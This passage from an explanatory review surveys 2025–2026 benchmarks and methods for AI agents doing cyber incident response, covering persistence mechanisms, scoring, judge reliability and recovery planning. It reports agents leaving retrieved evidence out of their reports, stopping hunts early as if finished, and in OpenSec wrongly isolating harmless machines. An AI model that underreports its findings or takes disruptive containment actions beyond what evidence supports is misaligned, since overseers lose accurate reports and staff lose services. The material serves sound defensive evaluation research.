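| Background service | The folder of service definitions | Yes, by alert |
| Malicious library | A hidden file among the system libraries, and a line in /etc/ld.so.preload | No |
| Script that runs at login | /etc/profile.d | No |
| Added login key | Root's list of accepted keys | No |
| Copy of the database | A hidden file in /tmp | No |

The alerts lead to the miner, the webshell, the scheduled task and the service. The attacker named the service "node-gc-helper", which sounds like a routine part of Node.js, the software that runs the application. An agent that questions the name can open the service's definition and see what it starts.

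The webshell was installed with the application's limited rights, but the scheduled task belongs to root, so the agent should infer that the attacker gained root access in between. It should then look for a program that ordinary users can run with root's rights, and the baseline checks list an unusual one. To explain how the attacker first got in, the agent has to find the Next.js version in the package files and recognise that it is vulnerable.

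No such chain leads to the malicious library. The agent has to know that /etc/ld.so.preload lists libraries that Linux loads into almost every program it starts, and that on most servers the file is empty or missing. On a running machine, a library loaded this way can hide files and programs from the investigator's own tools. It can't hide them when the agent examines a copy of the disk on another machine, so in this respect SecRespond is easier than investigating a live server.

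The login script and the added key do nothing until someone uses them, so the agent can only find them by checking every place where Linux starts programs or accepts logins, even where nothing looks wrong. The key is harder to judge because it looks like any other key in the file, and the agent can't ask the staff whose it is. A plan that upgraded Next.js and removed everything listed in the alerts would close the original way in, but the attacker could still log in as root with the key.

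### Five dimensions and 280 checkpoints

To compare results across such different machines, Wang and colleagues first list 52 general abilities, which they call capability items, in five dimensions.

| Dimension | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion entity | 12 | Mining program, webshell, attacker's internet address |
| Persistence mechanism | 21 | Scheduled task, added login key, malicious service |
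| Baseline risk | 7 | Weak login settings, exposed database |
| Vulnerability risk | 4 | Flaw in a web framework or Java component |
| Investigation and response quality | 8 | Finding the way in, reconstructing the attack, checking the repair |

Security experts then turned these into 280 checkpoints, each describing what the agent should find or fix on one machine. For example, "Scheduled task" is a capability item, and the task in root's cron file in Next.js-RCE is a checkpoint. Each machine has between 20 checkpoints (RDP-Service-Abuse) and 45 (Shiro-Fastjson), according to Wang and colleagues. Machines have equal weight in a model's overall score, so a checkpoint in RDP-Service-Abuse counts more than twice as much as one in Shiro-Fastjson.

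The 60–70% share of unflagged actions doesn't apply to the checkpoints. In SSH-Miner, seven of the 23 checkpoints concern unsafe settings, such as allowing the administrator to log in remotely, and the baseline checks already point to several of these. An agent can earn a good part of its detection score in SSH-Miner by confirming what the security product reported, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that it found 70% of the hidden traces. The score for persistence mechanisms is a better measure of how many hidden traces the agent found, although some of those mechanisms raise alerts too.

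### How the points add up

A checkpoint can earn up to three points for detection: one for reporting the problem, one for citing specific evidence such as a file path or log entry, and one for linking it to the right cause. It can earn up to two for planning. A technically correct repair earns one point, and the other requires the plan to cover verification, unusual cases and side effects. The score on each scale is

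score = points awarded ÷ maximum points

where the maximum is 3 for detection and 2 for planning. Three model judges mark each checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues average their scores. They then average over all the checkpoints on a machine and express the result as a percentage. They never combine detection and planning into one mark for a checkpoint. Some checkpoints have only one of the two scores, since reconstructing the timeline of an attack, for instance, leaves nothing to repair.

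Suppose an agent finds the malicious library in Next.js-RCE and quotes the line in /etc/ld.so.preload, but concludes that the attacker guessed a password. It gets the points for discovery and evidence but not for the cause, so its detection score is 2/3, or 67%. It correctly plans to remove the line and quarantine the library, but not to check that the library has stopped loading or that the website still works, so its planning score is 1/2, or 50%. If the agent also misses the added login key, it scores zero on both scales for that checkpoint, and its averages across the two checkpoints fall to 33% for detection and 25% for planning.

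The planning scale is harder than the detection scale. An agent that found every problem and proposed a correct repair for each, but never mentioned checking the repairs, would score 100% for detection and 50% for planning. A gap between the two scores therefore partly reflects how Wang and colleagues defined a complete plan. Their instructions to the agent on the Linux machines ask for a structured, prioritised plan but do not mention verification. It is fair to mark verification, because a competent responder would check the repairs anyway, but a low score may mean that the agent left out the checks rather than that its repairs were wrong.

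The judges set the detection score to zero if the agent invents a vulnerability, file or log. They set the planning score to zero if the plan could destroy data or interrupt a service and doesn't warn about it.

SecRespond has no specific penalty for labelling something harmless as malicious. An agent could call every scheduled task on the server malicious and still get full marks for identifying the attacker's. One of the 52 items covers honesty and confidence, which might catch some of these false alarms, but SecRespond has no equivalent of precision or a false-positive rate. It also has no clean machines, so it can't show whether an agent would recognise that a machine hadn't been breached.

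### Can the judges be trusted?

The judges are Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, three of the 23 models under test. Each reads the agent's reports alongside the checklist and may give credit only for what the reports state. Wang and colleagues found that any two judges gave exactly the same score on 72–75% of checkpoints. Most of the disagreement arose because some judges were stricter than others, and the GPT judge gave the lowest marks. No judge noticeably favoured its own developer's models.

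The same three judges mark every model, so a strict judge lowers all the scores but has little effect on the ranking. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, which would change with a different set of judges.

Wang and colleagues also asked a security expert to score 60 of the 280 checkpoints, on ten agent runs each, without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the judges' scores and differed from them by 0.15 points on average. The judges gave slightly lower scores than the expert, so they probably don't overstate the agents' performance.

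This is good evidence that the judges apply the checklist much as a person would, but weaker evidence about the planning scores, because the published agreement figures combine detection and planning. Judging whether a plan has considered its side effects is much more a matter of opinion than checking whether a report mentions a file, which is usually clear and so raises the correlation. Wang and colleagues also report that 98% of the scores were within one point of each other, but one point is half the marks on the planning scale. The comparison used only one expert, so it cannot show how much two experts would have disagreed. It also could not reveal a trace that the checklist had left out, because the expert used the same checklist as the judges.

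### Limits of a single disk

The agent has only one machine's disk, so it can't follow an attack to other machines. In NPM-Worm, a self-spreading program scans the internal network and saves what it finds. The agent can read those results but can't check whether the program reached any other machine, which would be the most urgent question in a real response.

The alerts supply a little of the information missing from a disk copy, such as the miner's connection to an outside address. But an attacker's tool that ran only in memory and raised no alert might leave no evidence for the agent to find.

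Wang and colleagues do not run the commands in the agents' remediation plans, although they validate a remediation when they build each machine. For the Windows machines, they tell the agent that someone will run its commands, but nobody does. The judges may not notice that a command would fail on the real server, and the agent never sees an error message that would let it correct the mistake.

Alibaba also has an interest in the results. It makes the Qwen models, as French notes, and four of the 23 models tested are from that family. None of the judges is a Qwen model, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall scores, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The disks, instructions and checklists are public, so other researchers can check the results. But future models may train on those checklists, and their high scores could then reflect memorised answers.

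## Hunting without alerts in the Cyber Defense Benchmark

Unlike SecRespond, which gives the agent a few alerts to start from, the Cyber Defense Benchmark provides none. Chona and colleagues give the agent a database of 75,000–135,000 Windows log records and ask for the exact times of the malicious events. The agent searches by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. It isn't told how many malicious events there are, so it has to decide when it has found enough.

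The benchmark dates from April 2026 and comes from Simbian, a Californian company that sells AI agents for security operations. Its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, is one of the paper's three authors.

### From recorded attacks to a database

Chona and colleagues took 106 known attack procedures from Security-Datasets, a public collection of logs from Windows machines on which someone had carried them out. A program combines several procedures into a campaign, and the 26 campaigns in the first test cover 105 procedures, or about four each. The logs include the Windows security log, which covers events such as logins, and the output of Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that records program starts and network connections in more detail.

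The recordings are public, so a model may have seen them in training and could then give the time of an attack from memory. To prevent this, the program shifts all the times and changes identifying details. Jacobs (2026), in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, mentions that it randomizes machine names and internet addresses. A model that remembered which hacking tool appears in a recording could probably still search for traces of it, but the scores are so low that memory can't have helped much.

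The answer key consists of log events that match rules written in Sigma, a public format for detection rules. Each rule describes a suspicious pattern, such as Microsoft Word starting PowerShell, the Windows command tool. A simple program can therefore check the agent's timestamps against the key without a model judge.

### A hunt, query by query

A later version of the test allows 50 queries per hunt, according to *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, an article from the security conference Black Hat MEA. The hunt below is invented, with numbers chosen so that its final score matches the best score in the first paper. Its database holds 100,000 records from one day on an office network.

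1. The agent counts the records of each type. Most describe routine changes to files and settings, but 2,400 record a program starting, which is few enough to search closely.
2. It searches those 2,400 for PowerShell commands in encoded form, because attackers use encoding to hide what a command does. There are six. Five ran on five machines at two in the morning and look like the work of administration software. Word started the sixth on a workstation at 10:42:07.
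3. Word rarely has a good reason to start PowerShell, so the agent looks for everything that this PowerShell session started. It finds three programs. Two are Windows tools that list users and administrators, and the third is an unfamiliar file called upd.exe.
4. It retrieves all the records for upd.exe on the workstation. The program connected to the same outside address every ten seconds for half an hour, 180 times in all. It also twice read the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials.
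5. The attacker may now have a password, so the agent lists the logins from this workstation to other machines after 10:42. There are 40.
6. It compares them with the morning's logins. Only one account is new, and it reached the file server at 11:20:31.
7. It looks at what that account did on the file server, and finds a new scheduled task and a program that packed documents into an archive.

The agent submits nine timestamps and ends the hunt with 43 queries left. It never searches the other workstations for upd.exe, which is also running on one of them.

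| What the attacker did | Events in the answer key | Timestamps submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Started PowerShell and three programs | 4 | 4 |
| Connected to the outside address | 180 | 1 |
| Read login credentials from memory | 2 | 1 |
| Logged in to the file server | 1 | 1 |
| Added a task and packed the documents | 2 | 2 |
| Attacked the second workstation | 51 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | 9 |

Nine out of 240 is 3.8%. A reader of the agent's report would learn how the attacker got in, which password to change and which server to examine, but would not learn about the second workstation.

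The second query is the hard one because the agent had no reason to look for encoded PowerShell except that attackers often use it. If this attacker hadn't used it, the agent would have had to try other common techniques and might have run out of queries before finding a first lead. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, the question includes that lead.

### The scores from April 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the original paper, finding 3.8% of the malicious events on average. The other four models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. No run by any model found every malicious event.

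Chona and colleagues also set a pass mark of 50% recall on every ATT&CK tactic, which they describe as the minimum for letting an agent work unsupervised. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50% recall on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other models reached it on none.

A week later, Simbian announced results for eleven models, none of which passed. Black Hat MEA gives these figures for three of them:

| Model | Malicious events found | "Coverage" score | Average cost per run |
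|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.49% | 0.46 | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 2.24% | 0.17 | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.44% | not given | $0.19 |

The same model got both scores, so the rise from 3.8% to 4.49% isn't progress. The set-up may have changed, since Black Hat MEA mentions a threat briefing that the agent receives before it starts, but the agent gets no hints according to the original abstract. The eleven models also included the newer Claude Opus 4.7, according to MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*, and it did not beat its predecessor.

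Jacobs reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro levelled off at around 2%, often because the agent stopped early, treating the task as finished. This may be easier to fix than an inability to recognise attacks. A harness could reject a final answer until the agent had used most of its queries, although the extra queries might not be useful.

### What 3.8% means

Neither the paper's abstract nor Simbian's announcement gives the number of malicious events in a campaign or a score for human hunters. The number of events affects what a model's score means. If a campaign has 50 malicious events, a model that finds 3.8% of them has found about two and probably doesn't understand the attack. If the campaign has 1,000, the model has found 38, which could include something from every stage.

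The second score in the table, 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.6, is an average over tactics and is ten times as high as the share of events the model found. Jacobs reports that the model scored highest on Resource Development, at 63%, and got 25% on Collection, the gathering of data to steal. These scores are hard to reconcile with finding under 5% of all events, unless the model did worst where events were most numerous, like the agent that submitted one of 180 connections, or the tactic score counts something coarser than events, such as techniques. In either case, 4.49% understates how well the model noticed the attacker's steps.

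Even on the more generous measure, Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 50% on eight of the 13 tactics in the first test. A model has to reach 50% on every tactic separately to pass, so news reports that compare its 46% with the 50% pass mark make the result look closer to a pass than it was.

Another 2026 benchmark tests directly whether agents find evidence and then leave it out. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 56 attacks from published reports on advanced persistent threats, skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time. They generated 16.4 million log records, of which fewer than 0.07% belong to the attacks. They score agents by attacker action rather than by single record. An agent gets credit for an action if it cites any combination of records sufficient to prove it, so it doesn't have to list 180 near-identical connections.

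Eleven models, tested on ten of the attacks in *APTInvestBench*, retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions on average. Their reports cited enough for only 25.0%, leaving out almost half of the proof the models had retrieved. Agents in the Cyber Defense Benchmark could well have left out evidence too, since they get credit only for the timestamps they submit. But poor reporting is only part of the problem, because the models in *APTInvestBench* never retrieved enough evidence for more than half of the provable actions.

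### Rules as an answer key

Deriving the answers from detection rules can distort the score in both directions. If a rule matches an administrator's legitimate command, an agent that rightly ignores the command loses recall. A rule can also match one action many times. An agent gets no credit for finding a malicious event that no rule matches, which might include an ordinary-looking scheduled task like the one at the shop.

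The events in the answer key are ones that public rules can pick out, which limits what the benchmark can show about unflagged traces. A company running the same rules would have received alerts for these events. Chona and colleagues have in effect removed the alerts and asked the agent to work out where they would have been. That is a fair test of an agent in a company with few detection rules, but it doesn't show whether an agent can find what the rules miss, which is the main reason for hunting in a company that has them.

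Anand and colleagues avoided this problem in the part of AuditBench that they staged themselves by noting when they carried out each step and labelling the logs from those notes. The labels therefore depend on what the attacker did, not on whether anyone had written a rule for it. But this method requires someone to stage every attack, whereas rules can label an existing recording.

### Simbian's 95% and the case for more structure

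Simbian concludes that a model needs a sophisticated harness to do this work. Kumar says the company has reached "95% accuracy in production enterprise environments" by using some of the techniques it recommends. Simbian sells such a harness, but the announcement includes no benchmark score for it and no explanation of what the 95% measures. If the figure refers to verdicts on alerts, and most of those alerts are false, an agent could score highly by dismissing them all.

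Kumar told MSSP Alert that buyers should press security companies for data. The obvious data here would be one model's scores on the 26 campaigns with and without Simbian's harness. Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, notes that consistent standards for judging such products are still emerging.

The general argument for a better harness is still plausible, since the tested models had only a basic working loop. A harness that ran the public Sigma rules over the database before the model's first query would probably find much of the answer key by itself. That would be sensible in a real company, but it would make this benchmark nearly pointless.

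CyberTeam, a benchmark from 2025, provides a different kind of structure by dividing a defender's work into a chain of 30 tasks (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting*). The model first works out who is behind a threat, then how the attacker behaves, how urgent the threat is, and what to do about it. It chooses which tasks to carry out at each stage, and the harness supplies nine standard operations, such as extracting names from a text or looking up related documents. Meng and colleagues report that models do better with this approach than when they reason freely.

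However, they use "threat hunting" in a much broader sense. In their worked example, the model receives a written account that already identifies the infected machine, the malicious attachment and the attacker's internet domains, so someone has already done the hunting. The chain helps a model use a finding, but it doesn't help an agent decide where to look for the first one among 100,000 records.

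### Newer models, with a clue to start from

All published scores for the Cyber Defense Benchmark predate GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6. Agents have done better in more recent tests on similar logs, but each test gave them some kind of clue.

The test with the largest clues is in *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), which compares what security agents achieve for their cost. Its defensive half uses Boss of the SOC, a public competition from the software company Splunk in which players investigate a defaced website and a ransomware attack. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%.

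These models aren't 20 times better at hunting than Claude Opus 4.6. Each of the 31 questions tells the agent what to find, and for 23 of them the agent also receives findings from earlier questions. It loses points for a wrong answer but gets a hint. The competition dates from 2017, and some models could still answer many of the questions, presumably from memory, when Kassianik and colleagues took away the tools.

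The strongest models came close to their best scores within about 20 tool calls per question. With double the budget, DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 500 more calls, but its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. More searching helps little when the agent has a definite question and searches badly. Raising the minimum effort might help more in a hunt, where models stop because they wrongly think they have finished.

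*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a much smaller clue, a single alert that may name only a mailbox and a time. The agent must uncover the rest of the attack in the simulated logs of a company with thousands of employees. The simulator adds harmless events that look suspicious, such as a login from abroad by someone who is travelling. Agents of five designs reported 82–88% of the attacker's internet and email addresses, and 61–72% of the addresses they reported were correct.

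One of LEGION's experiments suggests that the number of records isn't what makes hunting difficult. When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the number of events for one agent, its recall fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 and its precision from 0.69 to 0.65. The result might not hold in the Cyber Defense Benchmark, because agents there don't have a name to search for, which would let them ignore most of the extra records. The two benchmarks' recall figures also aren't comparable, because LEGION counts an address once however many log entries contain it.

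*APTInvestBench* comes closest to hunting among these newer tests. The agent starts with three leads and doesn't know that two of them are harmless. In a case based on a 2019 attack by the group APT27, one agent began with a suspicious web request and used the sender's address to find a later request for a page called error2.aspx. Server records showed that the web server's own software had created this file, which suggested that the attacker had planted it. The agent then traced a chain of programs, each started by the one before, to thinprobe.exe, and matched that program's outgoing traffic to an encrypted connection in the network logs. It also correctly dismissed a harmless certificate check from about the same time.

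GPT-6 Astra retrieved enough evidence for 80.3% of the provable actions when all the logs were available. Looking up the three leads alone would have produced 16.4%, so the model found most of this evidence through its own searches. The 80.3% is somewhat generous because it counts records that appeared in the search results whether or not the model understood them. The result is still strong evidence that a current model can uncover most of an attack from one weak, unconfirmed lead. The Cyber Defense Benchmark was built to test whether a model can find that first lead unaided, but its published scores only cover models up to April 2026.

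## Planning recovery by simulating each response

Once an agent has found an intrusion, it has to decide what to do first. If the shop's staff wiped the web server before copying its disk, they would destroy the evidence of how the attacker got in. In SecRespond, models write the whole remediation plan at once. An agent can instead choose one action at a time, after predicting what each option would lead to.

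Earlier systems mostly reviewed their own work afterwards. *IRCopilot* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, May 2025) divided a response between four language-model roles. The Planner broke the task into steps, the Generator worked out how to carry them out, the Analyst interpreted the results, and the Reflector reviewed the process and suggested improvements. On 130 small tasks from 12 practice machines, IRCopilot completed 1.5 times as many as GPT-4 alone, but only 1.14 times as many as the newer o1.

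### The agent's loop

Gao, Hammar and Li published the agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* in February 2026. It uses a 14-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of incidents. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The agent tracks recovery as six yes/no conditions.

| Condition | Met when |
|---|---|
| Containment | The attack can no longer spread |
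| Assessment | The defenders know its scope and severity |
| Preservation | They have saved the evidence |
| Eviction | The attacker has no access and no programs running |
| Hardening | The same attack would not work again |
| Restoration | Services and users are back |

Together these form the recovery state *s*, a list of six ones and zeros in the order of the table. It starts at (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and recovery is complete at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The agent then repeats these steps:

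1. It reads the logs, the alerts and a description of the network, and estimates the current state.
2. It guesses which ATT&CK tactics the attacker is using.
3. It proposes three actions.
4. For each action, it predicts the next state and the next alerts, chooses a follow-up action, and continues until the predicted state is all ones. It simulates three such recoveries per action.
5. It picks the action with the shortest average simulated recovery.
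6. It compares the alerts that follow with the ones it predicted. If they differ a lot, it asks a much larger model, GPT-5.2, for a better guess at the tactics.

The same small model proposes the actions and predicts their results. Nothing outside it checks the predictions in step 4.

### The rule for choosing

Let *c*(*s*, *a*) be the time that action *a* takes in state *s*. The agent tries to minimise the total recovery time

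J = c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + …

where the sum stops once the state is all ones. The agent can't calculate J in advance because it doesn't know how the real network will respond. It estimates the time for each candidate from its simulations:

Q(s, a) = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_M) ÷ M

Here C₁ is the total time of the first simulated recovery that begins with *a*, and M is the number of simulations, three in this case. The agent chooses the candidate with the smallest Q.

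Suppose the shop's staff have isolated the web server, believe they know the scope of the attack and have copied the disk, so the agent estimates the state as (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). It compares two actions. The times below are invented and in minutes.

| | Delete the miner and change the password | Rebuild the web server and replace the key |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself | 10 | 60 |
| First simulated recovery | 40 | 80 |
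| Second simulated recovery | 40 | 80 |
| Third simulated recovery | 100 | 80 |
| Average (Q) | 60 | 80 |

In the first two simulations of the deletion, the model predicts that the attacker is gone and that 30 minutes of hardening and restoration remain. In the third, it predicts that the attacker still has access, which takes another hour to remove. The agent chooses the deletion, since 60 is less than 80.

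This is the wrong choice, because the attacker's scheduled task is still on the server and only the third simulation was realistic. If the model's input had included the task, all three simulations would have taken 100 minutes and the agent would have chosen to rebuild. The lookahead rule worked as designed, but its input left out the task, which no alert had flagged.

The model's instructions make this kind of mistake harder to foresee because they allow a condition to change from false to true but never back. Once the model has marked eviction as complete in a simulated recovery, it can't simulate the miner returning at 3 a.m.

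### Training and accuracy

The 50,000 training examples came from a public dataset that Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu built for an earlier method, described in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025). They ran attacks on their own test network and wrote 500 examples with correct answers. They then had Gemini 2.5 and o3 generate similar ones, for a total of 68,000, so more than 99% of the dataset is synthetic.

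The fine-tuned model predicted all six conditions correctly in 98% of 17,600 test examples. The test examples apparently came from the same dataset used for fine-tuning, so the figure mostly measures agreement with answers that two other models generated about fictional incidents, which they also generated.

It was harder to predict the type and priority of the alerts that an attack would cause. The model's combined score for precision and recall was between 0.74 and 0.88 for the four most common combinations of attacker tactics, but only 0.57 for normal activity. Gao, Hammar and Li explain that alerts during normal activity are false alarms, which follow no pattern. But false alarms also occur during attacks, and the agent could mistake them for a sign that it had guessed the wrong tactics.

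### What "23% faster" measures

The tests of the agent used incidents from four public log collections, including malware on Windows XP, denial-of-service attacks and multi-stage intrusions. In one case, ransomware has infected a server and is contacting an outside address. The reference response has six actions: unplug the server, look for other machines contacting that address, copy the disk, wipe it, upgrade every server from Windows XP, and restore the data from a backup.

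The planning rule is written in terms of time, but the evaluation counts actions. Each action counts as 1 unit, or 2 if it is superfluous, and failing to recover fully counts as 20, so unplugging a cable counts the same as upgrading every server. GPT-5.2 judged whether the actions worked by comparing them with the reference responses, without anyone running them. It was not an independent judge, because it also helps the agent revise its guesses.

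| Method | Average recovery time, in units |
|---|---|
| The agent of Gao, Hammar and Li | 10.3 |
| The earlier method of Hammar and colleagues | 13.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 |
| o3 | 17.28 |

The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* recovered 23% faster than the earlier method and 36% faster than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the abstract describes recovery as up to 23% faster than with frontier models, meaning the most capable general models. Both leads are uncertain because the other four scores match those published by Hammar and colleagues in 2025 to the second decimal, so Gao, Hammar and Li seem to have copied them rather than rerun the tests. The 2025 paper counted failed recoveries separately, so part of each lead could come from the difference in scoring. All three frontier models also date from 2025.

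Removing lookahead from the agent raised the average from 10.3 to 16.2, which is better evidence that lookahead helps. Removing the comparison of alerts raised it less, to 12.62. That comparison had little chance to help because the logs were recorded before the agent existed, so they couldn't show whether its actions had worked.

The recovery time excludes the roughly 20 minutes the agent took to plan five actions. This delay would be serious in a ransomware attack, where the malware may encrypt files or spread within a few minutes.

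### A limit on hallucinated actions

The earlier method uses the same kind of lookahead but doesn't predict alerts. It adds retrieval, in which software picks out details such as vulnerability numbers from the logs and looks them up in outside databases. A model trained before 2021 might only isolate the server in response to a flaw discovered that year, but with the retrieved information it could propose a specific fix. Retrieval helped much less than lookahead. Removing retrieval raised the average recovery time from 13.46 to 14.68, while removing lookahead raised it to 20.87.

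Hammar and colleagues also tried to limit the probability that the agent chooses a hallucinated action, which they define as one that leaves the expected remaining recovery time unchanged, such as patching a flaw the server doesn't have. The agent can choose one if all its candidates are hallucinated, or if it has a useful candidate but a hallucinated one does better in the simulations.

If each candidate has a probability *h* of being hallucinated, and the candidates are independent, all N of them are hallucinated with probability *h*ᴺ. The researchers estimate *h* by checking a sample of L actions and finding the share that are hallucinated, h̄. The chance that this estimate is too low by ε or more is limited by

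P(h ≥ h̄ + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²L)

They checked 30 actions and used a confidence level of 99%, which makes ε about 0.28. In a hypothetical case where three of the 30 were hallucinated, *h* would be below 0.38 with 99% confidence, and the chance that three independent candidates were all hallucinated would be at most about 5%.

This only helps if the agent can recognise a useful candidate when it has one. Hammar and colleagues prove that it will do so when

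δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest saving in expected recovery time from any useful action. η is the most that the model's predicted probabilities for the next state can differ from the real ones, added up over all states. ‖J‖ is the longest expected recovery time in reality, and ‖J̃‖ is the longest in the model's predictions. The proof also assumes that both times are finite and that the agent runs enough simulations for its averages to be accurate.

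The condition is very strict. Suppose every useful action saves at least one step and the longest recovery takes six steps, both in reality and in the predictions. Then η must be below 1/84, or about 0.012. For an action that always contains the attack, the model could give all other outcomes a combined probability of at most 0.6%. It would have to be this accurate for every action in every state.

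In the experiment, the share of hallucinated actions stayed below the theoretical limit, but it fell roughly linearly rather than exponentially as the number of candidates grew. Hammar and colleagues conclude that the conditions were not fully met, and note that they ran only three simulations per action. The candidates probably weren't independent either, because the same model produced them from the same logs.

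The bound also doesn't cover omissions. At the shop, deleting the miner and changing the password both make progress, so neither counts as hallucinated. But a plan made up only of useful actions could still leave the stolen key working.

Hammar and colleagues say that in most cases a person should check the actions before anyone carries them out. *RAVEN* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with an earlier human check, which proposes a fix only after an analyst has approved its diagnosis.

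### Stopping when the predictions disagree

A later method gives the agent the option of not acting. In Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, the agent predicts how many steps would remain after each candidate action, and measures how much the predictions agree:

λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

Tᵢ is the prediction for candidate *i*, T̄ is the average prediction, and β sets how much disagreement lowers λ. If all the predictions agree, λ is 1. With the researchers' settings of three candidates and β = 0.9, predictions of 4, 4 and 5 steps give a λ of 0.82. This is below their threshold of 0.9, so the agent would ask for feedback before acting. In practice, the feedback could come from a security expert or from trying the action on a copy of the network.

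The researchers set the threshold using 100 cases in which the agent would have chosen a hallucinated action. The threshold should let the agent act in at most 5% of such cases if new incidents resemble those 100. Without this step, the share of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%. The agent asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of the requests were unnecessary.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. If all three predictions overlook the scheduled task, they can agree perfectly and the agent will go ahead.

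### Running the commands on a copy

A plan that succeeds in the model's simulation can still fail on real machines, which is the main weakness of these methods. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, August 2026) addresses this by having an agent try its commands on a digital twin, a working replica of the affected network. The agent first simulates how the attack could spread to decide which server to repair next. It then proposes commands for that server, tries them on the replica and rules out any that don't run.

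The test network had five servers, and the three attacks took over three, four and five of them respectively. The new agent fully recovered the network in about 90% of runs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were each below 75%. The earlier lookahead method, which did not use the replica, and a version of IRCopilot using the researchers' fine-tuned model reached 50–65%.

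The earlier lookahead method had failed in only 3% of cases in a written test. The attacks and the marking were different, so running the commands may not explain the whole drop in success. The drop is still strong evidence that success in a written test is a poor guide to whether the commands will work.

The 90% is probably too high for a real network, because Gao and colleagues scored the agent on the same replica it used for practice. A company's replica would differ from its real network in some ways, and those differences could make commands fail. The reported recovery times also leave out planning and trial runs, so they don't show how long a company would wait.

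Trying out a command can reveal that it fails, but not that the plan lacks a command it needs. In a separate test on recorded incidents, the fine-tuned model recognised persistence in two thirds of the incidents that involved it, and half of its reports of persistence were wrong. The descriptions of the three attacks on the replica mention no scheduled tasks, added login keys or other persistence mechanisms, so the agent could recover all five servers without finding any.

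## Deciding when to cut off a machine or account in OpenSec

An agent can diagnose an attack correctly and still do harm by cutting off the wrong machine. Gao and colleagues' written tests of recovery planning barely penalised this mistake. In a real company, isolating the wrong server can stop sales, and blocking the wrong internet domain can disable a service that staff depend on. But waiting gives the attacker time to reach more machines.

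When an agent only sorts alerts, as Begimher and colleagues' agent does, a false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time. Barnes built OpenSec, published in January 2026, to measure how often agents with more power cut off something harmless.

### How an exercise works

OpenSec simulates a phishing attack. The attacker sends an email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, opens the company's data and tries to send it out. A language model plays the attacker, but it can choose only among the moves the scenario allows at each stage. Barnes can store the model's choices and replay them, so two agents that behave the same way face the same attack.

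The defending agent normally has 15 steps. At each step, it can examine evidence, submit its final report, or contain a machine, domain or account. Every piece of evidence has a label with its source and trust level (untrusted, corroborated or verified).

A program scores containment from the actions the agent takes, regardless of what its report claims. The agent earns 1 point for each correct containment action and loses 0.5 for each wrong one, up to a cap for each category of mistake. It also earns 1 point for each fact about the attack it reports correctly and loses 0.1 for every step it takes. It loses nothing for failing to contain the attack. Barnes left that penalty for a later stage of training, once a model has learned to choose the right targets.

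### Two choices at step 4

The following exercise is invented because Barnes publishes no full transcript of one. On payday, a bookkeeper gets an email that appears to come from the payroll department, clicks the link and enters a password on a fake login page. The agent starts with an alert about the bookkeeper's account.

| Step | What the agent does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the alert | The account logged in from an unfamiliar address at 9:14 |
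| 2 | Opens the bookkeeper's recent email | A message sent at 9:06 claims to come from payroll and links to an imitation of the company's login page |
| 3 | Searches the login records | The 9:14 login used the correct password |

The agent has now correctly concluded that someone stole the password by phishing. Suppose that at step 4 it isolates the payroll server because the email mentioned payroll. This is premature, because the attacker wrote the email and no log connects the payroll server to the attack. Isolating the server delays everyone's wages, and the attacker can still use the password.

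The agent would be justified in resetting the bookkeeper's account at step 4, because the login record is good evidence about that account and a mistake would lose the bookkeeper only a few minutes. The agent could then check the logins on the payroll server, find nothing unusual and leave the server running.

Acting early is therefore not a mistake in itself. An agent that waited until step 11 to reset the account would earn the same point for the reset, although the attacker might already have copied files from another server. An agent that isolated the payroll server and then reset the account would score 0.5 for containment, and Barnes would count the whole exercise as a false positive.

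### Results for the four models

Barnes tested four models from late 2025 on 40 exercises each.

| Model | Exercises with any containment | Exercises with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Containment actions taken after checking the target | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% | 3.45 |
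| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% | 2.37 |

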